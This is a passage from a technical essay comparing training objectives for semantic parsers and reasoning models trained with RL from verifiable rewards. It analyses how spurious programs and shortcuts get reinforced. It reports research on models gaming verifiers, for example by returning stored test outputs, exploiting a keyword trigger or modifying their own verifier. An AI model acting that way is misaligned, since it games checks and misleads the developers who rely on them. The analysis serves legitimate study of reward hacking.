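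Suppose the spurious program starts with a probability of 10%, the correct one with 0.1%, and a failing program with 89.9%. When the pass rate reaches 99% in this model, the spurious program has nearly all the probability. The correct one has fallen to about 0.03%, and the ratio between them has grown from 100 to about 2,900. The gradients of RL, GRPO and MML point the same way, so all three follow this path, though at different speeds. Training on the example then stops because nearly every rollout passes.

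Guu and colleagues show what this looks like in a real parser. One training instruction moves a man in a purple shirt and red hat to the right of another man, whom it also describes by his clothes. After MML training with beam search, the parser put a probability of 0.887 on

`move(index(allPeople, 2), 2)`

which moves the second person on the stage to position 2. This is consistent but spurious, since the instruction mentions no positions. The parser's next five programs also moved the second person, but to the wrong places. By the standard of the objective this was a success, because the parser's pass rate on the example was higher than under Guu and colleagues' own method, which spread its probability over several consistent programs, including correct ones. On test examples, the parser trained with beam search referred to people only by position and never by shirt or hat.

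### How other examples can correct the mistake

The analysis so far considers one example at a time, which Guu and colleagues point out in a footnote makes the problem look worse than it is. A real update averages over many examples. If several of them mention a yellow hat, the correct program for each contains `hasHat(yellow)`, but the spurious programs may refer to a red shirt in one example and to position 4 in the next. Updates toward the correct reading therefore add up, while those toward the spurious ones tend to cancel. This probably explains much of why parsers could learn from answers at all.

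Suppose that 100 examples mention a yellow hat, and that in each one the correct reading gets 10% of the push and a single spurious reading gets the other 90%. If the spurious readings are divided evenly among 30 kinds, each kind gets 3 units in total, compared with 10 for the correct reading. The correct reading ends up ahead, even though it was far behind in every example. But if it gets only 1% of the push each time, it ends up with 1 unit, compared with 3.3 for each spurious kind. Averaging can overcome a moderate disadvantage, but not always one of 99 to 1.

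It also works only if the mistakes differ from one example to the next, and different examples can share the mistake of naming people by position. The position number changes with the stage, but the `index` function is the same each time, so the updates toward it add up just as they do for a correct reading. That may be why the model still named people by position after training on thousands of examples.

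Language models also have general shortcuts, such as working out a few small cases and guessing the pattern. More varied problems would eliminate a coincidence that works on one problem, but not a shortcut that works on most. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training could even favour such shortcuts. Its author is concerned about one such shortcut, reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what will earn reward instead of just doing the task.

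### A proof that GRPO favours valid reasoning

The theorem of Wen and colleagues, mentioned earlier with J, gives a more optimistic view of language models. As before, c is the share of rollouts with valid reasoning and b is the chance that flawed reasoning passes. Let a be the chance that valid reasoning passes, which the earlier examples set to 1.

The proof makes two assumptions. One is that a is greater than b, which Wen and colleagues call "logical coherence" and attribute to pretraining. The other is that the group of rollouts is large enough for its mean m and standard deviation s to be close to their true values. The rest is short:

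1. The mean reward is m = ca + (1 − c)b.
2. The expected advantage of a valid rollout is (a − m)/s, which equals (1 − c)(a − b)/s.
3. The expected advantage of a flawed rollout is (b − m)/s, which equals −c(a − b)/s.

Since a is greater than b, valid rollouts have a positive expected advantage and flawed rollouts have a negative one. The update therefore makes valid reasoning more likely on average, even if only one rollout in a hundred was valid initially. Wen and colleagues also expect the gap between a and b to widen during training, which would speed up the improvement, but the proof does not establish this.

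*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by treating GRPO as natural selection among "reasoning modes", the recurring ways a policy approaches a problem. Modes that receive above-average reward become more common, and the others become less common. In this model too, the sign of J determines whether wrong modes shrink or grow overall.

Rad and colleagues also tested this prediction in the code experiments that produced the earlier figures for J = 0.3. They randomly flipped some of the verifier's verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved about 12.8% of validation problems. Its accuracy hardly changed at J = 0, reaching 13.4%, but fell to 0.16% at J = −0.1. Because the flips were random, every wrong program had the same chance of a false reward, so the experiment could not show what happens when one kind of wrong program passes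 more often than another.

### Evidence that reasoning improves

Wen and colleagues developed their theorem in response to a puzzle about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with RLVR beat their base models at K = 1, but that the base models caught up and often overtook them as K grew. They concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use reasoning paths it already has. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's extra correct answers come from flawed reasoning.

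One of their examples is an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number less than the squared length of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The base model treats the rhombus as a square. That would give 960, but the model also misplaces a corner, which halves the result to 480, the correct answer.

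To exclude such cases, Wen and colleagues use a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If D of G sampled rollouts meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. The fraction is the probability that K rollouts drawn from the sample include none of the D good ones.

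They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K at every value of K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. On the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 benchmarks, the gap was less clear because the base model could solve most problems within a few tries. The trained model did not improve on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Its training had covered only maths problems with integer answers.

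These results depend on another language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether the reasoning is valid. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution three times, reported results under three rules for combining the verdicts, and inspected some of the hardest cases by hand. If the judge's errors were independent, requiring all three checks to accept a solution would reduce a 20% false-positive rate to 0.8%. But the model may well make the same mistake all three times when an argument is persuasive.

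A large K also makes false positives matter more. If a base model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 100 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of those, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one. These errors would mostly help the base model, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. False rejections are a bigger worry because the judge is instructed to look for missing steps, so it might reject a brief but sound solution from the base model and accept a longer one from the trained model.

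Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the proportion of correct answers that had valid reasoning. This proportion rose from the first steps, as their theorem predicts, but slowly. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, the rate of correct answers rose faster than the proportion with valid reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that RLVR does not in general make a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning.

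### A shortcut can gain while flawed reasoning declines

The theorem treats all flawed reasoning as one group, so it can fail to account for a shortcut that very often reaches the right answer. The following calculation, which is not in Wen and colleagues' paper, uses their formula for the advantage but divides flawed reasoning into two kinds.

| Kind of reasoning | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Expected advantage |
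|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30% | 0.90 | +1.03 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 0.95 | +1.14 |
| Other flawed | 60% | 0.05 | −0.71 |
| *All flawed together* | *70%* | *0.18* | *−0.44* |

The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.395, and the standard deviation is about 0.489. Valid reasoning succeeds far more often than flawed reasoning overall, so the theorem applies. Flawed reasoning as a whole has a negative advantage, but the shortcut has the highest advantage.

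A shortcut can plausibly pass more often than valid reasoning. Code that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored outputs passes every time, while some sound programs run too slowly to pass. In maths, an answer matcher may reject a valid solution because of its notation. But even when valid reasoning passes more often, training reinforces a shortcut if its success rate is above the group's mean, which here is 0.395. On a problem that the policy usually gets wrong, the mean is low, so even a poor shortcut can exceed it.

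Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general form of this rule, known in biology as the Price equation. In its simplest form, selection changes the average level of a trait in proportion to the trait's covariance with fitness. In RL, reward takes the place of fitness. For a kind of reasoning with share k and success rate r, the covariance is k(r − m). This is +0.056 for the shortcut and −0.151 for flawed reasoning as a whole, so the same update can make the shortcut more common while making flawed reasoning rarer overall. They found that estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during GRPO training, and they warn that training can silently amplify undesirable traits in this way.

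The theorem's assumption can also become false during training. Suppose the success rates in the table stay fixed and each update multiplies the share of each kind of reasoning by a factor that grows exponentially with that kind's advantage, as in a standard model of natural selection. Valid reasoning then rises from 30% of rollouts to about 69%, while the shortcut rises to about 30% and other flawed reasoning almost disappears. At that point the mean reward passes 0.90, so valid reasoning is below average and its advantage turns negative. The shortcut then gradually replaces it.

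This is consistent with the proof because b is an average over a changing mixture. When valid reasoning peaks, the shortcut makes up about 94% of the remaining flawed reasoning, and b has risen from 0.18 to 0.90, which equals a, so the theorem no longer applies. Wen and colleagues expected b to fall during training, and they acknowledge that RLVR may reinforce incorrect reasoning when their assumption fails. Someone who watched only the early part of this run would see both accuracy and the proportion of valid reasoning improve.

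How soon the shortcut takes over depends on the form of the update. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, uses an update proportional to a strategy's advantage multiplied by its probability. For the table above, that gives 0.31 for valid reasoning and 0.11 for the shortcut, so valid reasoning would increase its lead at first. Geodesic simulated a faithful strategy with an average reward of 0.8 and a hack with a reward of 1. If both started out equally likely, the policy learned the hack. If the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the faithful strategy first and switched to the hack only after much more training, so a developer who stopped early enough would never see the switch.

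### Where a pretrained model starts

If an early lead tends to grow, the outcome depends heavily on which solutions are most probable at the start. Guu and colleagues' parser started from random weights, which gave short programs the lead. On problems where a pretrained language model usually reasons well, valid reasoning has the lead, so the feedback that harmed the parser reinforces valid reasoning instead. In Rad and colleagues' model, a mode that starts with zero probability can never appear, so training can't reward an absurd solution that the policy never writes.

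Several studies suggest that RLVR works largely by selecting from what a model learned in pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that RL can train a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems, and that choosing among those strategies sometimes matters more than improving them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that adjusting a few of the model's internal features recovers around 80% of the gain from RL. It also says that researchers disagree about whether RL expands a model's abilities. Barzdukas and colleagues showed selection directly in small language models, though they had first trained the competing behaviours into the models.

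The result of this kind of selection depends on the starting mix of valid reasoning and shortcuts, which gets worse as problems get harder. Suppose that on a hard problem the policy reasons validly in 0.1% of rollouts and uses a successful shortcut in 5%. In groups of eight rollouts, about one group in three contains the shortcut, but only one in 125 contains valid reasoning. The policy would normally be rewarded for the shortcut dozens of times before its first reward for a valid solution. By then the shortcut might pass so reliably that the problem provides little further training signal.

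Training on other problems could still prevent this, as it did for the yellow hat. If valid methods earn rewards on easier problems, they may become more likely on the hard one before the model settles on the shortcut. This depends on how much the problems have in common and whether the shortcut also works on the easier ones. It also depends on chance. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with the same starting probabilities sometimes learned different strategies, depending on which ones the policy sampled in the first few steps. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. It suggests testing the idea by varying how often a model shows some trait before RL and measuring how much of the trait remains afterwards.

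## Choosing the objective and the search strategy

An early lead can grow through the search, which selects the solutions the learner trains on, and through the objective, which sets their weights. Semantic parsing researchers changed both, and the best choice depended on how far they could trust the parser's ranking of programs. RLVR researchers have since proposed new objectives, mainly to help models learn more from hard problems, where accidental successes may also be more common.

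### Searching more widely and weighting more evenly

An ordinary beam search keeps the B most probable partial programs at each step. Guu and colleagues replaced it with *randomised beam search*, which fills each of the B places in turn with a random candidate with probability ε, and otherwise with the most probable candidate left. It never picks the same candidate twice, an advantage over sampling from the policy. If one program has 99% of the probability, nearly all of 32 samples will be copies of it, but a beam of 32 has 31 places for other programs.

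With B = 32 and ε = 0.15, accuracy on five-instruction examples rose from 20.1% to 33.5% in Scene (people on a stage), from 23.2% to 48.3% in Alchemy (beakers), and from zero to 34.3% in Tangrams (shapes). An ordinary beam with 128 places came close to that 48.3% in Alchemy but reached only 13.9% in Scene, less than with 32 places.

Guu and colleagues then changed the weights. Their *meritocratic update* raises each consistent program's MML weight to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

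q_β(z) = q_MML(z)^β / Σ q_MML(z′)^β

Suppose the search finds two passing programs, and the spurious one is 100 times as likely as the correct one. The table shows how β divides the weight between them, along with the accuracy Guu and colleagues measured on SCONE using randomised beam search.

| β | Spurious / correct weight | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MML) | 99% / 1% | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
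| 0.25 | 76% / 24% | 48.9% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

Equal weighting gained almost nine points in Scene and lost almost eleven in Tangrams. In Scene, the intermediate value was worse than either extreme, so a developer could not find the best β by adjusting it gradually. The difference between the domains may come from their programming languages. Tangrams programs, unlike Scene programs, can refer to objects only by position, so there are fewer ways for them to be right by accident.

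Equal weighting also discards what the parser has learned. If the correct program is the one that is 100 times as likely, β = 0 cuts its weight from 99% to 50%. If it is one of 20 passing programs, it gets 5% of the weight however confident the parser is, and training has to rely on other examples to cancel out the 19 incorrect ones. Guu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β, while the parser is unreliable, and raising it towards 1 later. In Alchemy, β = 0 reached good accuracy in half the time β = 1 took, but their final accuracies were close.

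A change to the network's input improved accuracy on Scene about as much as equal weighting did. Normally the network chose each token based on the last few tokens of the program. When Guu and colleagues replaced this input with the objects that those tokens had selected, Scene accuracy rose from 33.5% to 43.1% with ordinary MML weights. They suggest this limits the damage from a spurious step. If a program picks out the right person by the wrong description, the network can still learn the remaining steps as though the description had been right.

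### When committing to one program works better

Misra and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on SQA, a dataset of 6,066 short sequences of related questions about tables. They showed that most of the update rules in use were special cases of one *generalised update equation*:

Σ w(z) [∇score(z) − Σ u(z′) ∇score(z′)]

The outer sum runs over the programs the search found. The *intensity* w(z) sets how strongly the update raises the score of program z. The *competing distribution* u(z′) sets which programs' scores the update lowers. Choosing w and u separately produces new algorithms as well as the familiar ones.

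| Update | Scores it raises | Scores it lowers | SQA test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (basic RL) | One program sampled from the policy, by its reward | All programs, by probability | 2.4% |
| MML | All consistent programs, by probability | All programs, by probability | 31.0% |
| Meritocratic, β = 0 | All consistent programs, equally | All programs, by probability | 31.3% |
| Meritocratic, β = ∞ | The most probable consistent program | All programs, by probability | 41.6% |
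| Maximum margin reward | The highest-scoring consistent program | The worse program that comes closest to it or most outscores it | 43.2% |
| MAVER, a new variant | The highest-scoring consistent program | Every worse program that scores too high, equally | 43.7% |

Raising β from 1 to ∞ added more than ten points, while lowering it to 0 made almost no difference. Misra and colleagues argue that an update should credit one program when the search is good and spread credit across several when it is poor. Their own test supports this, since biasing the search towards programs that shared words with the question improved MAVER by 6.0 points and MML by only 1.3.

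Accuracy did not guarantee correct programs, though. The parser trained with MAVER but without that bias came to prefer spurious programs for about half of its training questions.

*Hard EM* commits to one solution in the same way. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard method for training with hidden variables, and the "hard" version picks one value for the hidden variable instead of averaging over all of them. In *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (2019), the learner starts with a precomputed list of possible solutions for each question. It repeatedly picks the solution to which the model gives the highest probability, then trains the model to raise that probability. This beat earlier approaches by 2 to 10 points on six tasks, including reading comprehension and semantic parsing. For the method to work, the list must contain the correct solution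 and the model must soon rank it first.

Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, kept the expected-reward objective of RL and fixed its search instead. Their method, MAPO, works as follows:

1. Before training, it explores programs at random and stores the consistent ones in a memory for each question. It records which beginnings it has fully explored, so it never tries the same program twice. For WikiTableQuestions, it generated 50,000 programs per question.
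2. During training, it draws one program from the memory and one from the policy. It chooses among the stored programs in proportion to their current probability.
3. It weights the stored program by the memory's total probability, but never by less than a fixed minimum, α.

The minimum keeps training from ignoring improbable programs, the problem that made RL fail on SCONE. Without the minimum, or without the systematic exploration, accuracy on WikiTableQuestions stayed below 10%. The full method reached 42.3% on the development set, compared with 39.7% for MML, 39.3% for hard EM and 36.8% for equal weighting, all using the same memory. An ensemble of ten MAPO parsers reached 46.3% on the test set, 2.6 points above the previous best.

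Liang and colleagues attribute the poor result of equal weighting to spurious programs. A parser might answer "what is two times two" with 2 + 2, and equal weighting would keep raising that program's probability as strongly as the correct one's. MAPO also keeps spurious programs in memory, but a spurious program's share of the weight shrinks if the policy comes to give another program a higher probability.

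They also conclude that expected reward is a better objective than MML, though they don't establish why. One possible reason is that when all of a question's stored programs remain improbable, often none of them is correct. MML still gives that question as much weight as any other, while MAPO gives it only the minimum weight.

Equal weighting was the best choice in Scene, made no difference on SQA, and was the worst of the memory-based methods on WikiTableQuestions. It seems to help mainly when spurious programs start with much higher probability than correct ones and the parser ranks programs poorly. These conditions hold for a pretrained language model on some hard problems, but probably not on most of its training problems.

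### The objectives behind current algorithms

In RLVR, the choice of objective is easy to miss because it is implicit in how the algorithm scales its advantages. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that when rewards are 0 or 1, several algorithms maximise an increasing function of the pass rate P, averaged over prompts. This function is close to log P, as in MML, for algorithms that train only on the successful samples, and proportional to arcsin √P for GRPO with large groups.

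These functions differ in how much weight they give to prompts of different difficulty. In the next table, the weight is the total push towards passing rollouts, scaled so that MML gives every prompt a weight of 1. Two rows cover newer algorithms, which the following paragraphs explain.

| Algorithm | Function of P | Weight at P = 0.5 | Weight at P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | P | 0.50 | 0.01 |
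| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √P | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| F-GRPO with γ = 0.5, large groups | 2√P | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| MaxRL with 16 rollouts | Approximation to log P | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| MML | log P | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to P itself. If there were only one prompt, maximizing any of them would be the same problem, because they all increase with P. A sufficiently flexible model would also reach the same optimum under all of them, with all its probability on answers that pass. Davis and Recht compare the dispute over GRPO and REINFORCE to one between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better choice varies by task.

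*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case for log P. Its method, MaxRL, starts from the expansion

log P = −[(1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …]

where (1 − P)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary RL uses only the first term. The paper proves that averaging the gradient over the successful rollouts, instead of over all N, gives an unbiased estimate for the first N terms. More rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to MML, as well as making the estimate less noisy.

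The change to the code is one line. Where GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, MaxRL divides by their mean:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / m

In a group of eight rollouts, each success gets an advantage of +1.67 if three pass and +7 if only one does. A lone success therefore counts about four times as much as each of three successes, compared with about twice as much under GRPO.

MaxRL generally outperformed GRPO in the experiments. On randomly generated mazes, a small transformer trained by MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze did better than one trained by GRPO with 128. The largest test used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when models had a single attempt at each problem. With many attempts, it beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons.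 GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to solve problems by repeated attempts, assuming a perfect verifier to pick out a correct attempt.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same weighting and gives a formula for its effect. With N rollouts, a prompt with pass rate P has an expected weight of 1 − (1 − P)^N, the probability of at least one success. At a pass rate of 1%, this weight is 0.15 for 16 rollouts and 0.72 for 128. Increasing the number of rollouts in MaxRL also shifts weight to the hardest prompts.

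### Rare successes and small groups

GRPO finds solutions by sampling, so it has the weakness that randomised beam search was meant to avoid. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often an update would miss a rare kind of correct solution. If the pass rate is P and the rare kind has probability τ, the chance that a group of N rollouts changes the policy without containing the rare kind is

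(1 − τ)^N − (P − τ)^N − (1 − P)^N

With P = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the chance that a group produces an update without including the rare solution is 48% for two rollouts, 84% for eight, 52% for 32 and 8% for 128. Very small groups often produce no update because all their rewards are equal, and very large groups usually include the rare solution. Groups of eight, which are common in practice, usually produce an update but miss the rare solution.

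Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − m)^γ, where m is the fraction of rollouts that passed and γ is usually 0.5. This reduces the updates on prompts the policy already solves most of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B with eight rollouts, average single-attempt accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 38.6%. Pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as GRPO achieved with 32 rollouts. Pass@256 on maths rose in all nine combinations of model and algorithm they tried, by 3.9 points on average.

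The base model had already scored 70.5% on pass@256, so in the main example F-GRPO mostly preserved solutions that GRPO would have lost. It is less clear whether those solutions were worth preserving, since Wen and colleagues traced many of a base model's extra correct answers to flawed reasoning. F-GRPO and MaxRL both count a rollout as correct if its final answer is correct, and neither paper's main text considers answers that are right by accident. Plyusov and colleagues did find that F-GRPO's solutions used more varied strategies, as judged by GPT-5.1, but varied strategies can include bad ones.

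Their comparisons also include changes to GRPO that more closely resemble the older remedies. An entropy bonus, which encourages varied output much as randomised search did, raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.5%. "Rewarding the Unlikely", which gives extra reward to rare correct rollouts and so resembles the meritocratic update, raised it to 69.1%. Neither changed single-attempt accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

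### Why prompt weights do not remove spurious solutions

Like the older objectives, MaxRL and F-GRPO differ in how much weight they give each prompt, but not in how they divide the reinforcement among the solutions that pass. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a broad family of RLVR algorithms by two settings, one for which prompts to emphasise and one for the balance between reinforcing successes and discouraging failures. Both settings depend only on the prompt's pass rate, so every success on a given prompt gets the same advantage.

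The meritocratic update did change this division, but it is hard to apply to written reasoning because it needs a list of distinct programs with their probabilities. Two rollouts that use the same method almost never have the same wording, and the probability of a long text depends more on its length and phrasing than on its method. A developer would first have to group the rollouts by method. Even then, equal weighting (β = 0) would help valid reasoning only where a spurious method was more probable. Where the valid method was 100 times as probable as the spurious one, equal weighting would raise the spurious method's share from 1% to 50%.

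Correcting for the verifier's known error rate does not separate the two either. If a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong outputs pass at random, subtracting ρ⁺ from every reward and dividing by J makes the average reward right, but every passing rollout still gets the same reward. GRPO's reward rescaling would also cancel the correction, so researchers apply it afterwards. Gupta and Joshi report that corrections of this kind help with random errors, but that one of them failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. None of the studies they reviewed had tested these corrections on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

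Prompt weights do affect how many of the rewarded solutions are spurious across the whole dataset. Suppose that flawed reasoning passes 2% of the time on every prompt, and that half the prompts are easy, with valid reasoning in 50% of rollouts, and half are hard, with valid reasoning in 1%. By the earlier formula, about 2% of the passes are spurious on the easy prompts and 66% on the hard ones. Spurious solutions then receive the following share of the push towards passing rollouts:

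| Objective | Share that goes to spurious solutions |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 6% |
| GRPO, large groups | 11% |
| F-GRPO with γ = 0.5, large groups | 15% |
| MaxRL with 16 rollouts | 20% |
| MML | 34% |

Valid reasoning still becomes more likely on average in this example, even under MML, by the theorem of Wen and colleagues. The larger share matters mainly if many of the lucky passes come from one shortcut, because the updates towards it then add up across prompts.

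When only one rollout in a group passes, MaxRL's positive update comes entirely from that rollout, even if it passed by luck. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that any method that strongly favours sampled successes can commit to one kind of solution before it discovers a rarer one.

Researchers disagree about how much credit these rare successes should get. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that GRPO gives them too little. At a pass rate of 1%, a success is really 0.99 above the expected reward. But a group of eight leads to an update only if it contains at least one success, so its mean reward is at least 0.125 and GRPO measures the success as at most 0.875 above the mean. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) instead has the policy try different strategies for a prompt and gives a success less credit if its strategy usually fails. This should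 reduce the effect of flukes, but it also penalises valid strategies that are difficult to carry out, and it would favour a shortcut that nearly always passes.

Even with a perfect verifier, giving hard prompts more weight does not always help. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of a family of objectives that multiply the gradient of P by P^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives ordinary RL and γ = 1 gives MML. The best γ depends on the metric, on how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and on noise, which grows when an update is based on one or two successes. In this analysis, a γ below 1 can do better than MML.

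### What happens with imperfect verifiers

The prediction about hard prompts assumes that successes on them are more often spurious. The audits of written solutions suggested this, as does *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), which tested models on logic problems at four levels of difficulty and found shortcuts heavily concentrated in the two harder levels. These problems require a general rule, but the checker tests only whether the rule labels the given examples correctly, so a model can pass by listing the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a shortcut rate of up to 74% for one model on hard tasks. Longer training also mattered, as one version of the open model Olmo began to use shortcuts after extended RLVR.

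*FAPO* (2025) found a different pattern in mathematics. Between 20% and 40% of correct rollouts from various models had flawed reasoning. When the researchers simulated learning by sorting problems according to pass rate, the flawed share stayed at about 30%, so flawed reasoning must succeed far more often on easier problems. It would succeed about 3% of the time when the pass rate is 10% and about 55% of the time when it is 80%. Many flawed solutions to problems the model has nearly mastered are probably almost right. If the flawed share is the same at every pass rate, giving more weight to hard prompts does not increase the overall proportion of successes that are flawed, although their flaws may be more serious.

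With code, the quality of a task's tests can matter more than its difficulty. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied RLVR on programming tasks whose ordinary test suites let some wrong programs through. An audit of how leaky each task's tests were, done before training, predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. The share of false positives was 44 percentage points higher on leaky tasks than on clean ones. Yet accuracy on fuller tests was only 0.2 points lower than with a better reward, and Gupta and Joshi note that the false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. A wrong program that passes one task's weak tests probably teaches the policy little that works on other tasks.

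Shortcuts that do work on other tasks are much more harmful. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and true accuracy on arithmetic fell from 85.6% without the flaw to 0.6% with it. The policy didn't exploit the trigger when it worked only half the time. Honest attempts usually succeeded on these tasks, so that trigger was worse than average. On prompts with a pass rate of 3%, the same trigger would be far better than average, and an objective close to MML would give those prompts extra weight. The survey also reports that policies able to modify their own verifier learned to do so most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

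Random errors are less worrying, but only in some forms. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with deliberate noise in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by at most two points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Hard prompts may explain part of the difference. If every rollout in a group fails, flipping the whole group marks them all as passing, but the rewards are still equal, so the group does not change the policy. Flipping one reward creates a lone false success, which gets the largest advantage GRPO can give. MaxRL would make that advantage even larger.

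A better algorithm is unlikely to make up for bad rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced half of the reference answers with wrong ones and tested several improved versions of GRPO. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data.

None of these experiments varies the weight on hard prompts with an unreliable verifier, so they test the prediction only indirectly. A direct test would train the same model with GRPO and with MaxRL on programming tasks with leaky tests, then use fuller tests to count the wrong programs each learned to write. The leaky-test study already has the tasks and the audit needed.

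Until someone runs that test, MaxRL is safest on tasks with a strong verifier, such as a thorough test suite. On other tasks, a developer can compare each prompt's pass rate with b, the estimated chance that flawed reasoning passes. If the pass rate is 3% and b is 2%, valid reasoning accounts for only about a third of the passes, so extra weight on that prompt mostly rewards flawed reasoning that passed by luck. Valid reasoning's share rises to about 95% if the pass rate is 30% and b is unchanged. The developer can hold back prompts of the first kind until their pass rates rise, but training then goes without some of the hard problems from which MaxRL gains most.

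The alternative is to lower b. For multiple-choice questions, *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) proposes adding wrong options, which makes a random guess less likely to succeed. Adding options does not help when the model's flawed reasoning systematically favours the right option.

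## Testing the same solution on other inputs

Running the same solution on another input, where a flawed method and a valid one give different results, is a more direct remedy than adding answer options. In the athletics example, an altered table exposed the program that looks for the largest race time. The hard part is knowing the correct answer for the new input. Semantic parsing researchers have taken it from the dataset, paid workers, a reference program and a vote among the candidate programs, and each source introduces its own errors.

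### Four images for each sentence

The Natural Language for Visual Reasoning dataset (NLVR) pairs every sentence with four images, so a program can be tested on more than one input. Each image shows boxes of objects in various shapes, colours and sizes, and has its own label for whether the sentence is true. The parser has to predict that label for sentences such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall". A wrong program has about an even chance of giving the right label on a single image, so Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, rewarded a program only if it was right about all four. If a wrong program's four results are independent, its chance of passing falls from 1/2 to 1/16.

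The earlier formula for the spurious share shows that this helps a lot when the policy is fairly good. If 20% of the policy's solutions are valid, the share of rewards that goes to spurious solutions drops from 67% to 20%. If only 1% are valid, that share drops from 98% to 86%, and it would take ten images to bring it below 10%.

Independence is an optimistic assumption. A program that checks for "at least three yellow squares" and one that checks for "exactly three" disagree only on an image with four or more, so both pass if none of the four images has that many. The wrong programs closest to the correct one are therefore the hardest to rule out, and they are also the ones a half-trained parser is most likely to produce. Even with the four-image rule, Goldman and colleagues could not train a parser on the labels alone, which they attributed to both the remaining spurious programs and the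 difficulty of the search.

### Choosing altered tables for people to answer

WikiTableQuestions has only one table per question, so Pasupat and Liang made more. They called the altered tables *fictitious worlds* and used them as follows:

1. Redraw the cells in each column from that column's own values. Keep sorted columns sorted, and make sure that anything the question names, such as "1st", still appears.
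2. Make 30 such tables and run every consistent program on all of them.
3. Group the programs that return the same results on all 30.
4. Pick the five tables that would best tell the groups apart, ask people to answer the question for those five, and discard every group that disagrees with their answers.

Grouping reduced the roughly 25,000 consistent programs per question to an average of 1,237 groups. When Pasupat and Liang used 300 tables instead of 30, only 5% of the programs split off from their original group, so 30 random tables already separate nearly all the programs that more tables of the same kind could separate.

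Three of the groups for the athletics question give these results:

| Program | Original table | Altered table 1 | Altered table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1st-place row (correct) | Thailand | China | Finland |
| 1st-place row with the largest time | Thailand | Germany | China |
| Row for the year before the last one | Thailand | China | China |

A person's answer for table 1 would eliminate the program that uses times but not the one that subtracts a year. An answer for table 2 would eliminate both. But the method has to choose tables before anyone knows which group is correct, so it prefers tables that divide the groups finely. Let Q be the set of groups, all assumed equally likely to be correct, and let F_t be the groups that return the results t on the chosen tables. The uncertainty that remains, on average, after people answer is

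(1/|Q|) Σ |F_t| log |F_t|

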